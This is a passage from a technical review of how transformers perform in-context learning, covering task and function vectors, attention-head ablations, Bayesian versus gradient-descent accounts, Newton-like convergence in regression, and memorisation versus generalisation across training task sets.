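This match has the same weakness as the one-layer regression results, because "look up what came next" describes the same sum with fewer assumptions. Only a second step that corrects the first would favour gradient descent over the lookup description, and a head that just copies has no such step.

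### Task vectors and function vectors

Other studies found that a language model can condense the examples in a prompt into a single vector. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) proposes that the model's earlier layers turn the examples S into a vector θ(S), and its later layers use θ to answer the query x without going back to the examples.

To test this, they had to make θ independent of the query and keep the later layers from accessing the examples. They gave the model a prompt such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →", where "Plum" is a dummy query, and saved the activation at the last arrow in a middle layer. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's activation in that layer with the saved vector.

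They tested this on 18 simple tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. On average, the models kept about 80–90% of their normal in-context accuracy, compared with 10–20% when they had neither examples nor the vector. The results varied by task. LLaMA 13B named a country's capital correctly 17% of the time without examples, 84% with the vector and 86% with examples. On English-to-Spanish translation, Pythia 2.8B reached only 26% with the vector, compared with 76% with examples.

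In a normal prompt the later layers can still attend to the examples, so Hendel and colleagues also gave a model examples of one task and inserted the vector for another. In one test, the examples put verbs in the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form. The model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. This is good causal evidence that the vector determines the task. The same vector also works for many queries, unlike the weight changes that Dherin and colleagues describe, which generally differ from one query to the next.

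Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced similar vectors to particular attention heads. They first recorded each head's average output on correct prompts for a task. Next they shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average. A head's score is how much this raises the probability of the right answer. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they kept the ten highest-scoring of its 448 heads. The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task.

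They then added the vector to the activations about a third of the way through each model. These are average accuracies over six tasks:

| Model | No examples | No examples, vector added | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

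The test used only questions a model got right with ten normal examples, so accuracy of 100% would mean the vector fully replaces those examples. Accuracy with the vector is much closer to 100% when the prompt includes shuffled examples than when it includes none. Shuffled examples still show the format and the kind of answer required, and the vector evidently doesn't supply all of that.

Function vectors also work in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt "When I think of the word [query word], it usually means", GPT-J produced the word's antonym 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it. Adding a vector in the late layers has much less effect. Todd and colleagues infer that a function vector triggers later computations that perform the task, rather than performing it itself.

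Neither study explains how the model builds the vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) still calls this poorly understood and conjectures that the vector is a linear combination of the examples. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) added a training loss that encourages a small transformer to form a task vector at its fifth layer. On GINC, the artificial language of Xie and colleagues, the added loss made in-context learning more robust to random errors in the prompt.

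### Which heads matter more

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads by each score had no overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. The scores are still related, since function-vector heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

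Yin and Steinhardt ablated selected heads by replacing their outputs with averages, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Ablating function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than ablating induction heads, especially in larger models. They then repeated the test on each type of head, sparing any that scored in the top 2% for the other type. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads had about as little effect as ablating random heads. Ablating the remaining function-vector heads still caused large drops in accuracy.

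By contrast, in models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than ablating function-vector heads did, though the gap narrowed as model size increased. Much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues therefore comes from their using one term for two abilities.

The comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads, however. Yin and Steinhardt chose these heads for their effect on correct answers to prompts with examples, but chose induction heads for their attention patterns on random tokens. They then tested both groups on prompts with examples. They did use separate tasks for selection and testing, but sparing the top function-vector heads also spares the induction heads most likely to matter. The safest conclusion is that copying random text well doesn't by itself make a head important for these tasks.

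Induction heads can matter a lot when the answer has to come from the prompt. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to predict artificial token sequences. Ablating all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance and severely impaired a 3-billion-parameter model, while ablating random heads had little effect. This makes sense because the regularities in an artificial sequence can only be found in the sequence itself. In contrast, a prompt about capitals usually doesn't contain the answer for an induction head to copy.

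In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 in training, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, and they found no head that changed in the other direction. They speculate that learning induction helps models learn the more effective function-vector mechanism. This would not explain the function-vector heads whose induction scores were low throughout training.

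### Recognising a task or learning one

In the prompt "France → Paris, Spain → Madrid, Germany →", the examples only indicate that the prompt is about capitals. Without them, "Germany →" could just as well be followed by a language or a continent. This is task recognition, the same idea as skill recognition. Linear regression requires task learning instead.

Task vectors fit task recognition well. When Hendel and colleagues converted LLaMA 13B's vector for the capitals task into words, the top ten included "capital" and "cities", which were not in the prompt. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) used a single example, "Germany" with the label "Berlin", to test whether a model internally produces the word "capital". It found signs of recognition on some datasets but not others.

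The best-known evidence for recognition is from *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), which replaced the labels in the examples with random ones, so an enthusiastic film review might be labelled negative. On a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks, accuracy fell only slightly. The set of possible labels, the kind of input text and the overall format mattered much more. If wrong labels hardly matter, the model can't be fitting a function to the input-label pairs, by gradient descent or any other method.

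Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, showed that this conclusion depends on the size of the model. They note that most earlier experiments used models with at most 13 billion parameters and 16 examples. They tested three model families, with up to 175 billion parameters, on 16 classification datasets. Their prompts had correct labels, random labels, or arbitrary symbols that consistently stood for the classes. A model given random labels can only recognize the task. With arbitrary symbols, it has to learn the task from the pairs, because nothing in pretraining links, for example, "negative review" to "1".

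With random labels, accuracy was roughly the same at every model size and number of examples. Even the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 beat guessing by about 10 points with eight examples. With arbitrary symbols, small models did poorly, but accuracy rose steeply with model size and with more examples. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with symbols as with correct ordinary labels. The 2022 results therefore hold for small models but understate what larger models learn from the input-label pairs.

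The larger models may still be learning only a little. With two classes and two symbols, only two assignments are possible, so a model that already distinguishes good reviews from bad ones needs to work out only which symbol stands for which class. Pan and colleagues themselves say that this could be an advanced form of recognition.

### Four circuits in one small transformer

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) show in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* that the same architecture can develop either kind of mechanism, depending on its training. They generate a fixed set of K Markov chains with ten states each. A Markov chain is a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. They then train a two-layer transformer to predict the next state in sequences from these chains.

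The network can generalise, using only statistics from the sequence, or memorise, by identifying which of the K chains produced the sequence and retrieving its stored transition probabilities. It can do either with the frequencies of single states or with pairs of neighbouring states. Gibson and colleagues traced a circuit for each combination by cutting connections and measuring how the predictions changed:

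| Strategy | Circuit | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Generalise from single states | Attention averages over the sequence, and the prediction follows the overall frequencies | Early in training, for almost any K |
| Generalise from pairs | An induction head averages what followed earlier occurrences of the current state | K above about 94 |
| Memorise, using single states | Feed-forward layers use the frequencies and the current state to retrieve a stored chain | K below about 94 |
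| Memorise, using pairs | A "task recognition head" summarises all the pairs in one vector, which a feed-forward layer decodes | K below about 7,000, after enough training |

The task recognition head computes

φ_n = (1/n) Σ_i λ(s_{i−1}, s_i), followed by the prediction ψ(s_n, φ_n)

The first attention layer and a feed-forward layer turn each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ. The second attention layer averages these vectors, and the last feed-forward layer, ψ, combines the average, φ_n, with the current state. φ_n is a task vector. When Gibson and colleagues moved it from a sequence generated by chain B into one generated by chain A, the network predicted using B's transition probabilities.

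The threshold near 94 depends on which circuit forms first during training. Memorising takes longer when there are more chains, but the induction head takes about the same time to form however many there are. Making the induction head form more slowly roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the network the chain's identity, which speeds up memorising, raised the threshold about tenfold.

With between 94 and roughly 7,000 chains, the network first generalises and later switches to memorising, which gives a lower training loss. With more chains, it apparently can't store and retrieve enough of them for memorising to lower the loss further. The upper figure is less certain because Gibson and colleagues extrapolated it from how long the switch took. Another of their estimates is about 5,000.

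However, a task vector does not prove recognition. In a simplified version of the task recognition head, the vector could carry the transition statistics themselves if it was large enough and K was high, and the network then generalised to new chains without an induction head.

### Rivals or parts?

These circuits fit comfortably with the Bayesian account, and some of them are good candidates for how a network carries out the inference. Memorising means inferring which known chain is in use, a simple case of latent-concept inference. Let T_k(a, b) be the probability that chain k moves from state a to state b. Leaving aside the first state, the log-likelihood of the sequence under chain k is

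Σ_i log T_k(s_{i−1}, s_i)

This is a sum with one term per pair, so averaging pair vectors is a natural way to compute it. The computation is like the coin counter's, but with many hypotheses instead of two. Gibson and colleagues also trained probes on the task vectors and concluded that the vectors encode the posterior over chains, not the transition statistics. Together with the transfer experiment, this result is much better evidence for a Bayesian mechanism than matching outputs could be.

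Induction heads can approximate Bayesian inference too. Zhou and colleagues describe work by Edelman and colleagues (2024) in which induction heads on Markov chains approach the Bayes-optimal prediction. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) describes similar findings. The approximation can be poor when the current state has occurred only a few times. Suppose it has occurred five times before and state B followed it three times. Averaging what came next gives B a probability of 3/5 = 0.6. With ten states and a uniform prior on the transition probabilities, the Bayesian answer is (3 + 1)/(5 + 10) = 0.27. After 500 occurrences with B following 300 times, the two answers are 0.60 and 0.59. A network that matches the Bayesian prediction on short sequences therefore needs more than averaging, such as a feed-forward layer that corrects for the prior.

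The gradient account fits less well. Induction heads can look like a single gradient step, but identifying a chain and retrieving its stored probabilities doesn't resemble fitting a model by gradient descent, and neither does recalling capitals in response to a prompt. These findings count against the general claim that in-context learning is gradient descent, but not against the regression results for small trained networks.

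Task vectors could still be part of a gradient-based mechanism. Hendel and colleagues point out that the regression studies assume a known set of parameters for gradient descent to adjust, and they present their work as a search for such parameters in language models. If a task vector is a linear combination of the examples, either one gradient step from zero or plain averaging could produce it. The test is again whether the vector improves from layer to layer.

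## Telling apart algorithms that give the same answers

Researchers who want to know which algorithm a network runs usually start by comparing its answers with those of known methods. Identifying the algorithm this way is hard in linear regression because the main candidates often give exactly the same answers.

### Why the candidates agree

The Bayesian prediction equals a ridge prediction when the prior and the noise are both Gaussian, and Bayes' rule shows why. With prior variance τ² and noise variance σ², the log of the posterior is, up to a constant,

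log p(w | D) = −‖y − Xw‖² / (2σ²) − ‖w‖² / (2τ²)

The first term comes from the likelihood and the second from the prior. Multiplying by −2σ² shows that the most probable w is the one that minimises

‖y − Xw‖² + (σ²/τ²) ‖w‖²

This is the ridge regression objective with penalty λ = σ²/τ². The posterior is Gaussian, so its most probable w is also its mean. Predictions are linear in w, so averaging predictions over the posterior gives the same result as predicting with the mean w.

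As the noise goes to zero, so does λ, and ridge regression becomes least squares. Gradient descent from w = 0 reaches the same solution. Each step adds a linear combination of the inputs x_i to w, so w is always one itself, and only one exact fit has that form. Any other exact fit adds a component perpendicular to all the inputs, which makes w longer without changing the predictions on those inputs, so gradient descent finds the shortest exact fit.

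A network could reach the same answer by averaging over hypotheses, inverting a matrix or taking many small gradient steps, and we can't tell from its final outputs which method it used.

### Choosing the test data

Even methods that generally disagree can agree on a particular dataset. Here are the weights that three rules fit to two pairs of examples:

| Examples | Least squares | One gradient step of size 0.4 | Ridge with penalty 1 |
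|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), (2, 4) | 2 | 2 | 1.67 |
| (1, 2), (1, 2) | 2 | 0.8 | 1.33 |

With one input dimension, each rule multiplies Σxy by its own factor. Least squares uses 1/Σx², the gradient step uses 0.4/2 = 0.2, and ridge uses 1/(Σx² + 1). On the first dataset, Σx² is 5, so least squares and the gradient step happen to use the same factor, 0.2. On the examples (2, 4) and (0, 0), Σx² is 4, so the gradient step agrees with ridge, and both give 1.6.

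If Σx² were 5 in every test prompt, even a million prompts would not distinguish least squares from the gradient step. The test data have to include cases where the candidate algorithms give different answers, and a high agreement score is weak evidence for one algorithm unless the others score lower on the same data.

### Two constructions

Akyürek and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of this kind. They began by proving that a transformer could run two quite different algorithms. Their proofs use four basic operations (copying, multiplication, division and linear combination), each taking one layer.

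Multiplication is the surprising one, since a feed-forward network has no obvious way to multiply two of its inputs. The construction uses the curvature of GeLU, a smooth function that many transformers apply inside their feed-forward layers. For small a and b,

√(π/2) · [GeLU(a + b) − GeLU(a) − GeLU(b)] ≈ ab

With a = b = 0.1, the left side is 0.0099 and the true product is 0.01.

The first algorithm is gradient descent on one example at a time. The second computes the exact ridge solution without taking gradient steps. It stores the inverse of a matrix A, which starts as λI, and corrects the inverse for each new input x with the Sherman–Morrison formula:

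(A + xxᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − (A⁻¹x xᵀA⁻¹) / (1 + xᵀA⁻¹x)

For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) with penalty 1, the stored inverse goes from 1 to 1/2 to 1/6. Multiplying 1/6 by Σxy = 10 gives 1.67, the ridge weight in the table. The network must store a d × d matrix, so this construction needs vectors whose size grows with d², while the size needed for gradient descent grows only linearly with d.

The trained networks almost certainly did not run either construction as written. The proof for gradient descent uses nine operations per example, so eight examples would take about 70 layers, but the main trained network had 16.

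### Which rule fits best

Akyürek and colleagues trained that 16-layer network on noiseless regression with 8 inputs and 40 examples per prompt. They compared methods by the squared difference between their predictions and by the weights those predictions imply. To find a method's implied weights, they gave it the same examples with many different queries and fitted a linear function to its predictions. They then measured the squared distance between the fitted weights of two methods.

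The network was closest to least squares on both measures, with a squared difference below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. Nearest-neighbour averaging, one gradient step and a single pass of gradient descent through the examples all fitted considerably worse. The network still matched least squares with fewer than 8 examples, which are too few to determine the weights.

The experiment did not compare the network with a long run of gradient descent, which would have matched as well as least squares did. It therefore rules out only gradient descent that stops very early. The match is also only approximate. When there were few examples, the network's predictions were not quite linear in the query, while least squares, ridge and gradient descent all give linear predictions.

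Adding noise made for a better test, because the Bayesian account then predicts a specific ridge penalty, σ²/τ², which minimises the expected error. The researchers varied σ² and τ², and in every setting ridge regression with this penalty fitted the network best. This is good evidence that the network computes the posterior mean, although it doesn't show how.

They then varied the number of layers, again without noise, and compared predictions on prompts with fewer than 8 examples:

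| Layers | Best-fitting rule |
|---|---|
| 1 | One gradient step, though the fit was poor in absolute terms |
| 2 to 4 | Ridge regression |
| 8 or more | Least squares |

Least squares gives the best possible answer on this task, so the shallow networks were not ideal Bayesian predictors. Akyürek and colleagues describe the changes as transitions between algorithms, but a single algorithm that takes more steps in deeper networks could produce much the same pattern. On the examples (1, 2) and (1, 2), a second gradient step moves the weight from 0.8 to 1.28, close to the ridge weight of 1.33, and further steps approach the least-squares weight of 2. Gradient descent might therefore look like ridge regression in shallower networks and like least squares in deeper ones.

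Reducing the size of the vectors caused a similar shift. Vectors of 16 numbers were enough for a ridge-like fit with 8 inputs, and 32 numbers were enough with 16 inputs. Storing the matrix for a Sherman–Morrison update would take 64 numbers with 8 inputs and 256 with 16. Akyürek and colleagues note that the trained networks evidently use their space more efficiently than the constructions do.

To look for intermediate steps, the researchers trained probes on a network for problems with 4 inputs. The probes could recover XᵀY, the sum of each input times its output, from about layer 7, and the least-squares weight vector from about layer 12. Small nonlinear probes worked better than linear ones, which suggests the network encodes these quantities differently from the constructions. As a control, they trained another network on tasks where every hidden weight was 1, so it had nothing to learn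 in context. Probes on that network were much worse at recovering XᵀY.

These results support the idea that the network builds up a solution in stages. They don't favour one algorithm over another, because all the main candidates compute XᵀY first and the weights later. Gradient descent from zero starts with a step along XᵀY, and least squares and ridge multiply XᵀY by an inverse matrix. Probing for something only one candidate needs, such as the inverse matrix, would be more decisive.

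### Comparing the layers with Newton's method

Another approach is to compare the whole sequence of intermediate answers instead of only the last one. Fu, Chen and colleagues did this in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023), using the set-up of Garg and colleagues, a 12-layer transformer given up to 40 examples with 20 input variables each. They froze the trained network and fitted a new output layer to the activations at each depth to get one set of predictions per layer. The predictions improved steadily with depth, and the question was whether they did so at the pace of gradient descent or faster.

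Gradient descent is a first-order method, meaning that it uses only the slope of the loss. Second-order methods also use the curvature, which for least squares is the matrix S = XᵀX. The one that Fu and colleagues studied most closely is a form of Newton's method that finds the inverse of S by repeated correction. It keeps an estimate M of the inverse and updates it by

M_{k+1} = 2M_k − M_k S M_k, with weights w_k = M_k Xᵀy

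If M were exactly the inverse, I − MS would be zero. Substituting the update into this expression gives

I − M_{k+1}S = (I − M_k S)²

so each iteration squares the error. An error of 0.5 becomes 0.25, then 0.0625, then 0.004. Gradient descent instead multiplies the error in each direction by a fixed factor, so an error that halves at each step goes from 0.5 to 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625.

Newton's method needs far fewer steps than gradient descent when high accuracy is needed. To reach an error of ε, gradient descent takes on the order of κ log(1/ε) steps, where κ, the condition number, is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of S. Newton's method takes on the order of log κ + log log(1/ε) steps.

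For each layer, Fu and colleagues found how many iterations of Newton's method and how many steps of gradient descent gave errors most similar to the transformer's. They measured similarity by the cosine between the transformer's list of errors and each method's. From layer 3 to layer 9, each additional layer matched about three more Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. They conclude that the transformer approximates a second-order method.

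They also tested data with a condition number of 100. Half of the 20 directions had a variance of 100 and the other half a variance of 1, and the directions changed at random from prompt to prompt. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge on these data, but the 12-layer transformer still did about as well as 21 Newton iterations. Because the directions keep changing, no fixed rescaling of the gradient works for every prompt. The result is therefore also evidence against the transformer using a fixed preconditioner, which Ahn and colleagues found to be optimal for a single layer.

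Finally, they proved that a transformer with k + 8 layers can run k Newton iterations if it uses ReLU attention instead of softmax and every position can attend to all the others. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) gives a similar construction for linear attention, with two layers per iteration. These proofs show that a transformer of realistic depth could use Newton's method.

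### What a matching sequence can show

Matching a series of intermediate answers is more demanding than matching the final one, but it still doesn't single out an algorithm. Newton's method and gradient descent can even pass through the same answers. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), S is 5 and Xᵀy is 10. If Newton's method starts from M₀ = 0.1, it gives these weights:

| Newton iteration | M | Weight | Gradient steps that give the same weight |
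|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.1875 | 1.875 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.1992 | 1.992 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.199997 | 1.99997 | 16 |

The gradient steps here have size 0.2 and start from a weight of 0. The pattern is exact and holds with any number of inputs. If M₀ is a multiple of the identity matrix, k Newton iterations give the same weights as 2^k gradient steps of the corresponding size. Fu and colleagues start from a multiple of S instead, so k Newton iterations give the same weights as 2^k steps of a preconditioned form of gradient descent.

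The similarity scores alone aren't enough to tell the algorithms apart. At layer 8, the best match with Newton's method scored 0.988, after about 17 iterations. Gradient descent scored 0.982, but only after at least 400 steps. Conjugate gradient, a faster relative of gradient descent that does not use full second-order information, scored 0.990 after at least 24 steps, slightly higher than Newton's method. Fu and colleagues reject conjugate gradient because the number of steps it needs grows too quickly from layer to layer.

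The argument depends on how much progress the network makes per layer, and it assumes that one layer can't do the work of hundreds of gradient steps. That is reasonable for a layer that takes gradient steps one after another. But the same reasoning is a problem for Newton's method. The construction performs one iteration per layer, while the trained network advanced by about three, so a trained layer isn't performing the iteration in the proof. The new output layers add some uncertainty too, since they show what one can read from the activations at each depth, which might differ from what the network itself uses.

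Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer implements some second-order method, because BFGS, which estimates curvature from successive gradients, also improved about as fast as the transformer. Their comparison can still distinguish some learners. An LSTM trained on the same task did not improve from layer to layer, and its errors were most similar to those of gradient descent on one example at a time, with a similarity of 0.954 compared with 0.806 for the transformer.

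The evidence leaves only methods that reduce the error very quickly with depth, which rules out plain gradient descent with one step per layer.

### One update rule, two names

GD++, the variant that von Oswald and colleagues found in their deeper linear networks, does belong to this group. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) proves that, with suitable settings, GD++ needs only on the order of log κ + log log(1/ε) steps, the same as Newton's method. It is fast because it transforms the inputs until the eigenvalues of XᵀX are nearly equal, and a single gradient step then almost solves the problem. Fu and colleagues accept in a footnote that GD++ can reach second-order rates, and regard this as support for their view.

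Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues found the same rule in networks trained to fill in a missing block of a matrix (*Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, 2025). Linear regression is a special case of this problem in which the visible blocks hold the example inputs, example outputs and query, and the missing block is the answer.

They read the algorithm from the weights by grouping similar values, deleting small ones and checking that performance did not suffer. This left one attention head per layer and two nearly diagonal matrices, described by three numbers. They then ran the extracted rule alongside the network and compared all the activations after each layer. The mean squared difference stayed below 0.0006. This is much better evidence for a mechanism than a match in predictions, because the rule comes from the weights and closely reproduces the activations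 after every layer. The result applies only to linear attention, whereas Fu and colleagues studied a standard softmax transformer.

Lutz and colleagues acknowledge that this is the update von Oswald and colleagues called GD++, but object to describing it as gradient descent. They argue that gradient descent searches for a set of parameters, while the network only transforms data and was never given any indication that parameters exist. They also consider the rule closer to Newton's method, with a direct prediction inside a loop that evens out the data.

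The first argument is fairly weak. The construction of von Oswald and colleagues doesn't store any parameters either, yet its predictions exactly match those of gradient descent on w. The second argument is stronger, because the fast convergence comes from transforming the inputs, which ordinary gradient descent never does. Lutz and colleagues prove a second-order convergence rate for the rule, though with somewhat different constants from the trained networks'. The two groups agree on the arithmetic, so no further experiment on these networks could settle which name to use.

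"Preconditioned gradient descent" is an equally broad label. *Context Collapse* analyses a two-layer linear transformer that uses the same weights in both layers, on problems with two inputs. The best preconditioner only rescales the gradient when there are fewer than 15 examples per prompt, but also rotates it when there are 15 or more.

### Division without dividing

Least squares with one input computes Σxy / Σx², but attention without softmax cannot divide one data-dependent number by another. Gradient descent instead builds up the quotient from multiplications and additions. In the example above, it computes 1/5 as 0.1 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …). Newton's method reaches the same number with fewer multiplications.

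*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) uses this observation to show how linear attention can compute the closed-form least-squares solution for regression with one input variable. It also reports that a trained transformer used the same implementation. A follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026), reports the same for masked linear attention, in which each position can use only earlier ones.

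Both experiments trained the network to output the least-squares estimate itself and added a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. They show that training can lead to this solution under those conditions, but a network trained in the usual way might learn a different one. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a transformer that solves regression must have learned one of the standard iterative methods.

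### Pushing the match until it breaks

A mismatch in outputs can be more informative than a match. If a network and an algorithm give different outputs for the same input, the network is not running that algorithm exactly.

Numerical precision offers one such test, because gradient descent can keep improving until it reaches the limits of the computer's arithmetic, here a squared error of around 10⁻¹⁴. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with up to 64 layers on problems with 5 unknowns and 20 noiseless equations. At first, each added layer reduced the error more than a step of gradient descent does, as Fu and colleagues had found. The error then stalled near 10⁻⁸, almost a million times higher than gradient descent's final error, and going from 32 to 64 layers made very little difference.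 The networks were also far more sensitive than gradient descent to targets larger than those in training.

Liu and colleagues trace part of the problem to multiplication, which both gradient descent and Newton's method require. They prove that a single softmax attention head can't square its inputs exactly. Their 8-layer transformer, trained only to multiply pairs of numbers, still had a squared error of about 10⁻⁶. The GeLU construction of Akyürek and colleagues also only approximates multiplication, though scaling the numbers down makes it more accurate.

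They conclude that transformers do not learn standard numerical algorithms. This is right if they mean exact versions of those algorithms. But an approximate version would also stall, because errors in the later steps would limit the final precision. Training would do little to improve that precision, since reducing an error of 10⁻⁸ hardly changes the loss. Fu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the slower progress in the last few layers of their model.

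Liu and colleagues also showed that the architecture and the training method both matter. They trained a three-layer network with linear attention to perform one gradient step, using a procedure designed for high precision. Networks trained this way reached errors of about 10⁻¹³ when applied repeatedly. This result provides a baseline for how a network that takes accurate gradient steps performs on the same test.

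In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) searched for inputs on which the candidate algorithms differ. They altered a few examples in a prompt so that a chosen model would give a particular wrong answer, then gave the altered prompt to other models. If two models compute the same function, an attack on one should produce the same wrong answer in the other.

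Attacks designed for one gradient step worked on trained one-layer linear transformers, as the theory predicts. They also increased the errors of standard softmax transformers, but did not steer them to the intended answer. This failure adds little to the earlier finding by Garg and colleagues that their 12-layer network was far more accurate than a single step. The comparison with least squares is more informative, because it matches these networks so well on ordinary prompts. On altered prompts their answers diverged, and the gap grew as the target answer became more unusual. The gap was larger when the attack targeted the transformer, which suggests that it has weaknesses that least squares lacks.

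Attacks also transferred poorly between larger transformers that differed only in their random training seed, but transferred well between networks with 3 or 6 layers. The larger networks had similar accuracy on ordinary prompts, so researchers using the usual comparisons would have concluded that they all used the same algorithm. Anwar and colleagues suggest that these networks may have learned different algorithms, but note that their evidence is behavioural. The networks might instead approximate the same algorithm in different ways, each with its own small errors that an attacker could exploit.

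## Changing the training tasks and the test inputs

Anwar and colleagues changed a few numbers in a prompt until transformers and least squares gave different answers. A broader test changes the distribution of prompts, either during training or afterwards. Ridge regression applies the same formula to any data, but training fits a network only to prompts that are likely in training, so the two can agree on those prompts and still differ on others.

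*A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Ahuja and Lopez-Paz, 2023) explains that training pushes a network towards ridge regression, or towards least squares if there is no noise, only on prompts that the training distribution can produce. On other prompts, the network's answers depend on the architecture, the optimiser and the loss. Gaussian inputs can take any value, so training on them formally covers every prompt, but very rare prompts hardly affect the loss.

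If only the inputs change, the best answer to any given prompt stays the same, but if the outputs become noisier, the best answer changes from least squares to ridge regression. A network that still uses least squares on the noisier outputs is applying the rule its training rewarded.

### A finite list of regression tasks

Garg and colleagues normally gave every training prompt a new weight vector. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues instead drew M weight vectors once from an 8-dimensional standard Gaussian and used only those in training. The inputs and noise were still new in every prompt. Prompts had up to 16 examples, and the noise variance σ² was 0.25.

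The memorising and generalising predictors therefore differ here. With equal prior weight on each of the M training vectors, the memorising predictor estimates

ŵ = Σ_m p_m w_m, where p_m ∝ exp(−Σ_i (y_i − w_m·x_i)² / 2σ²)

The generalising predictor, whose prior is the full Gaussian, is ridge regression with a penalty of 0.25.

Suppose there is one input dimension and the training tasks have only two slopes, −1 and 1. Every example in the prompt has x = 1, and the noise happens to be zero. The two predictors then estimate these slopes:

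| True slope | Memorising, 1 example | Memorising, 10 examples | Ridge, 1 example | Ridge, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (in training) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 2 (new) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.95 |

The memorising predictor is better on a slope from training, because one example is enough to identify the slope. On a new slope, it stays at 1 however long the prompt gets.

Raventós and colleagues trained 8-layer transformers on 128 million prompts each, varying the number of training tasks, M. With up to about 64 tasks, the networks performed like the memorising predictor, doing very well on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. The memorising predictor also approaches ridge regression when its list of tasks is long enough, but the networks did so with far fewer tasks.

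In one experiment, Raventós and colleagues kept the list of tasks fixed and increased the number of training prompts. With up to about 2¹⁴ tasks (16,384), the extra practice favoured memorising, as one would expect, and the networks' predictions moved away from ridge. With 2¹⁵ tasks (32,768) or more, the predictions moved closer to ridge. The crossover was the same whether they used larger batches or more training steps.

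Raventós and colleagues tested whether networks with many tasks would start to memorise if trained for longer. They trained smaller networks, whose threshold lay between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, for four times as long, and the threshold did not move. Below the threshold, networks first approached ridge and then turned towards memorising. The training time before this turn grew with the number of tasks, M, roughly in proportion to M^0.47. At that rate, going from 1,024 to 4,096 tasks should delay the turn by a factor of about 1.9, but networks with more than 1,024 tasks did not turn at all during training. This is good evidence that undertraining does not explain the result, though no finite run can rule out a very late turn.

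The threshold also rose slowly with the dimension of the problem, from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks in 8 dimensions to 2¹⁵ in 16 and 2¹⁶ in 32. The number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the dimension, so the networks can't have learned to generalise merely because their training tasks covered that space.

### Why "non-Bayesian"

Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour non-Bayesian because the network departs from the best Bayesian predictor for its own training distribution. That predictor memorises the training tasks and has a lower loss on them than ridge does. Above the threshold, a network therefore solves new tasks because it has failed to minimise its training objective.

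The label holds only relative to one prior, because ridge regression is exactly Bayesian for a Gaussian prior. The experiment refutes the prediction that follows from the squared-error version of the log-loss argument and the assumption that training finds the minimum.

Imprecise storage of the training tasks is not enough to explain why the transformer departs from the original prediction. If the network stored those tasks imprecisely, its prior would be M blurred points instead of M sharp ones, which would help on new tasks near old ones. Raventós and colleagues also built this predictor and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks, but the transformer still did better.

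Wurgaft and colleagues say that Panwar and colleagues, in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2024), also called networks that generalise beyond their training tasks "non-Bayesian". But Feder and Urbanke cite the same paper for finding Bayesian behaviour within and across families of regression tasks. Both descriptions can be right, because they refer to different priors.

### Fit against complexity

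If memorising gives a lower training loss, it is puzzling that a network should learn to generalise at all. Wurgaft and colleagues explain it as a trade-off between how well a predictor fits the training data and how complex it is. They trained small transformers on between 4 and 4,096 tasks, in three settings: linear regression, predicting the next ball drawn from an urn, and labelling noisy items. They then modelled each network's output as a mixture of the memorising predictor M and the generalising predictor G:

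prediction = p·M + (1 − p)·G, where log [p / (1 − p)] = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

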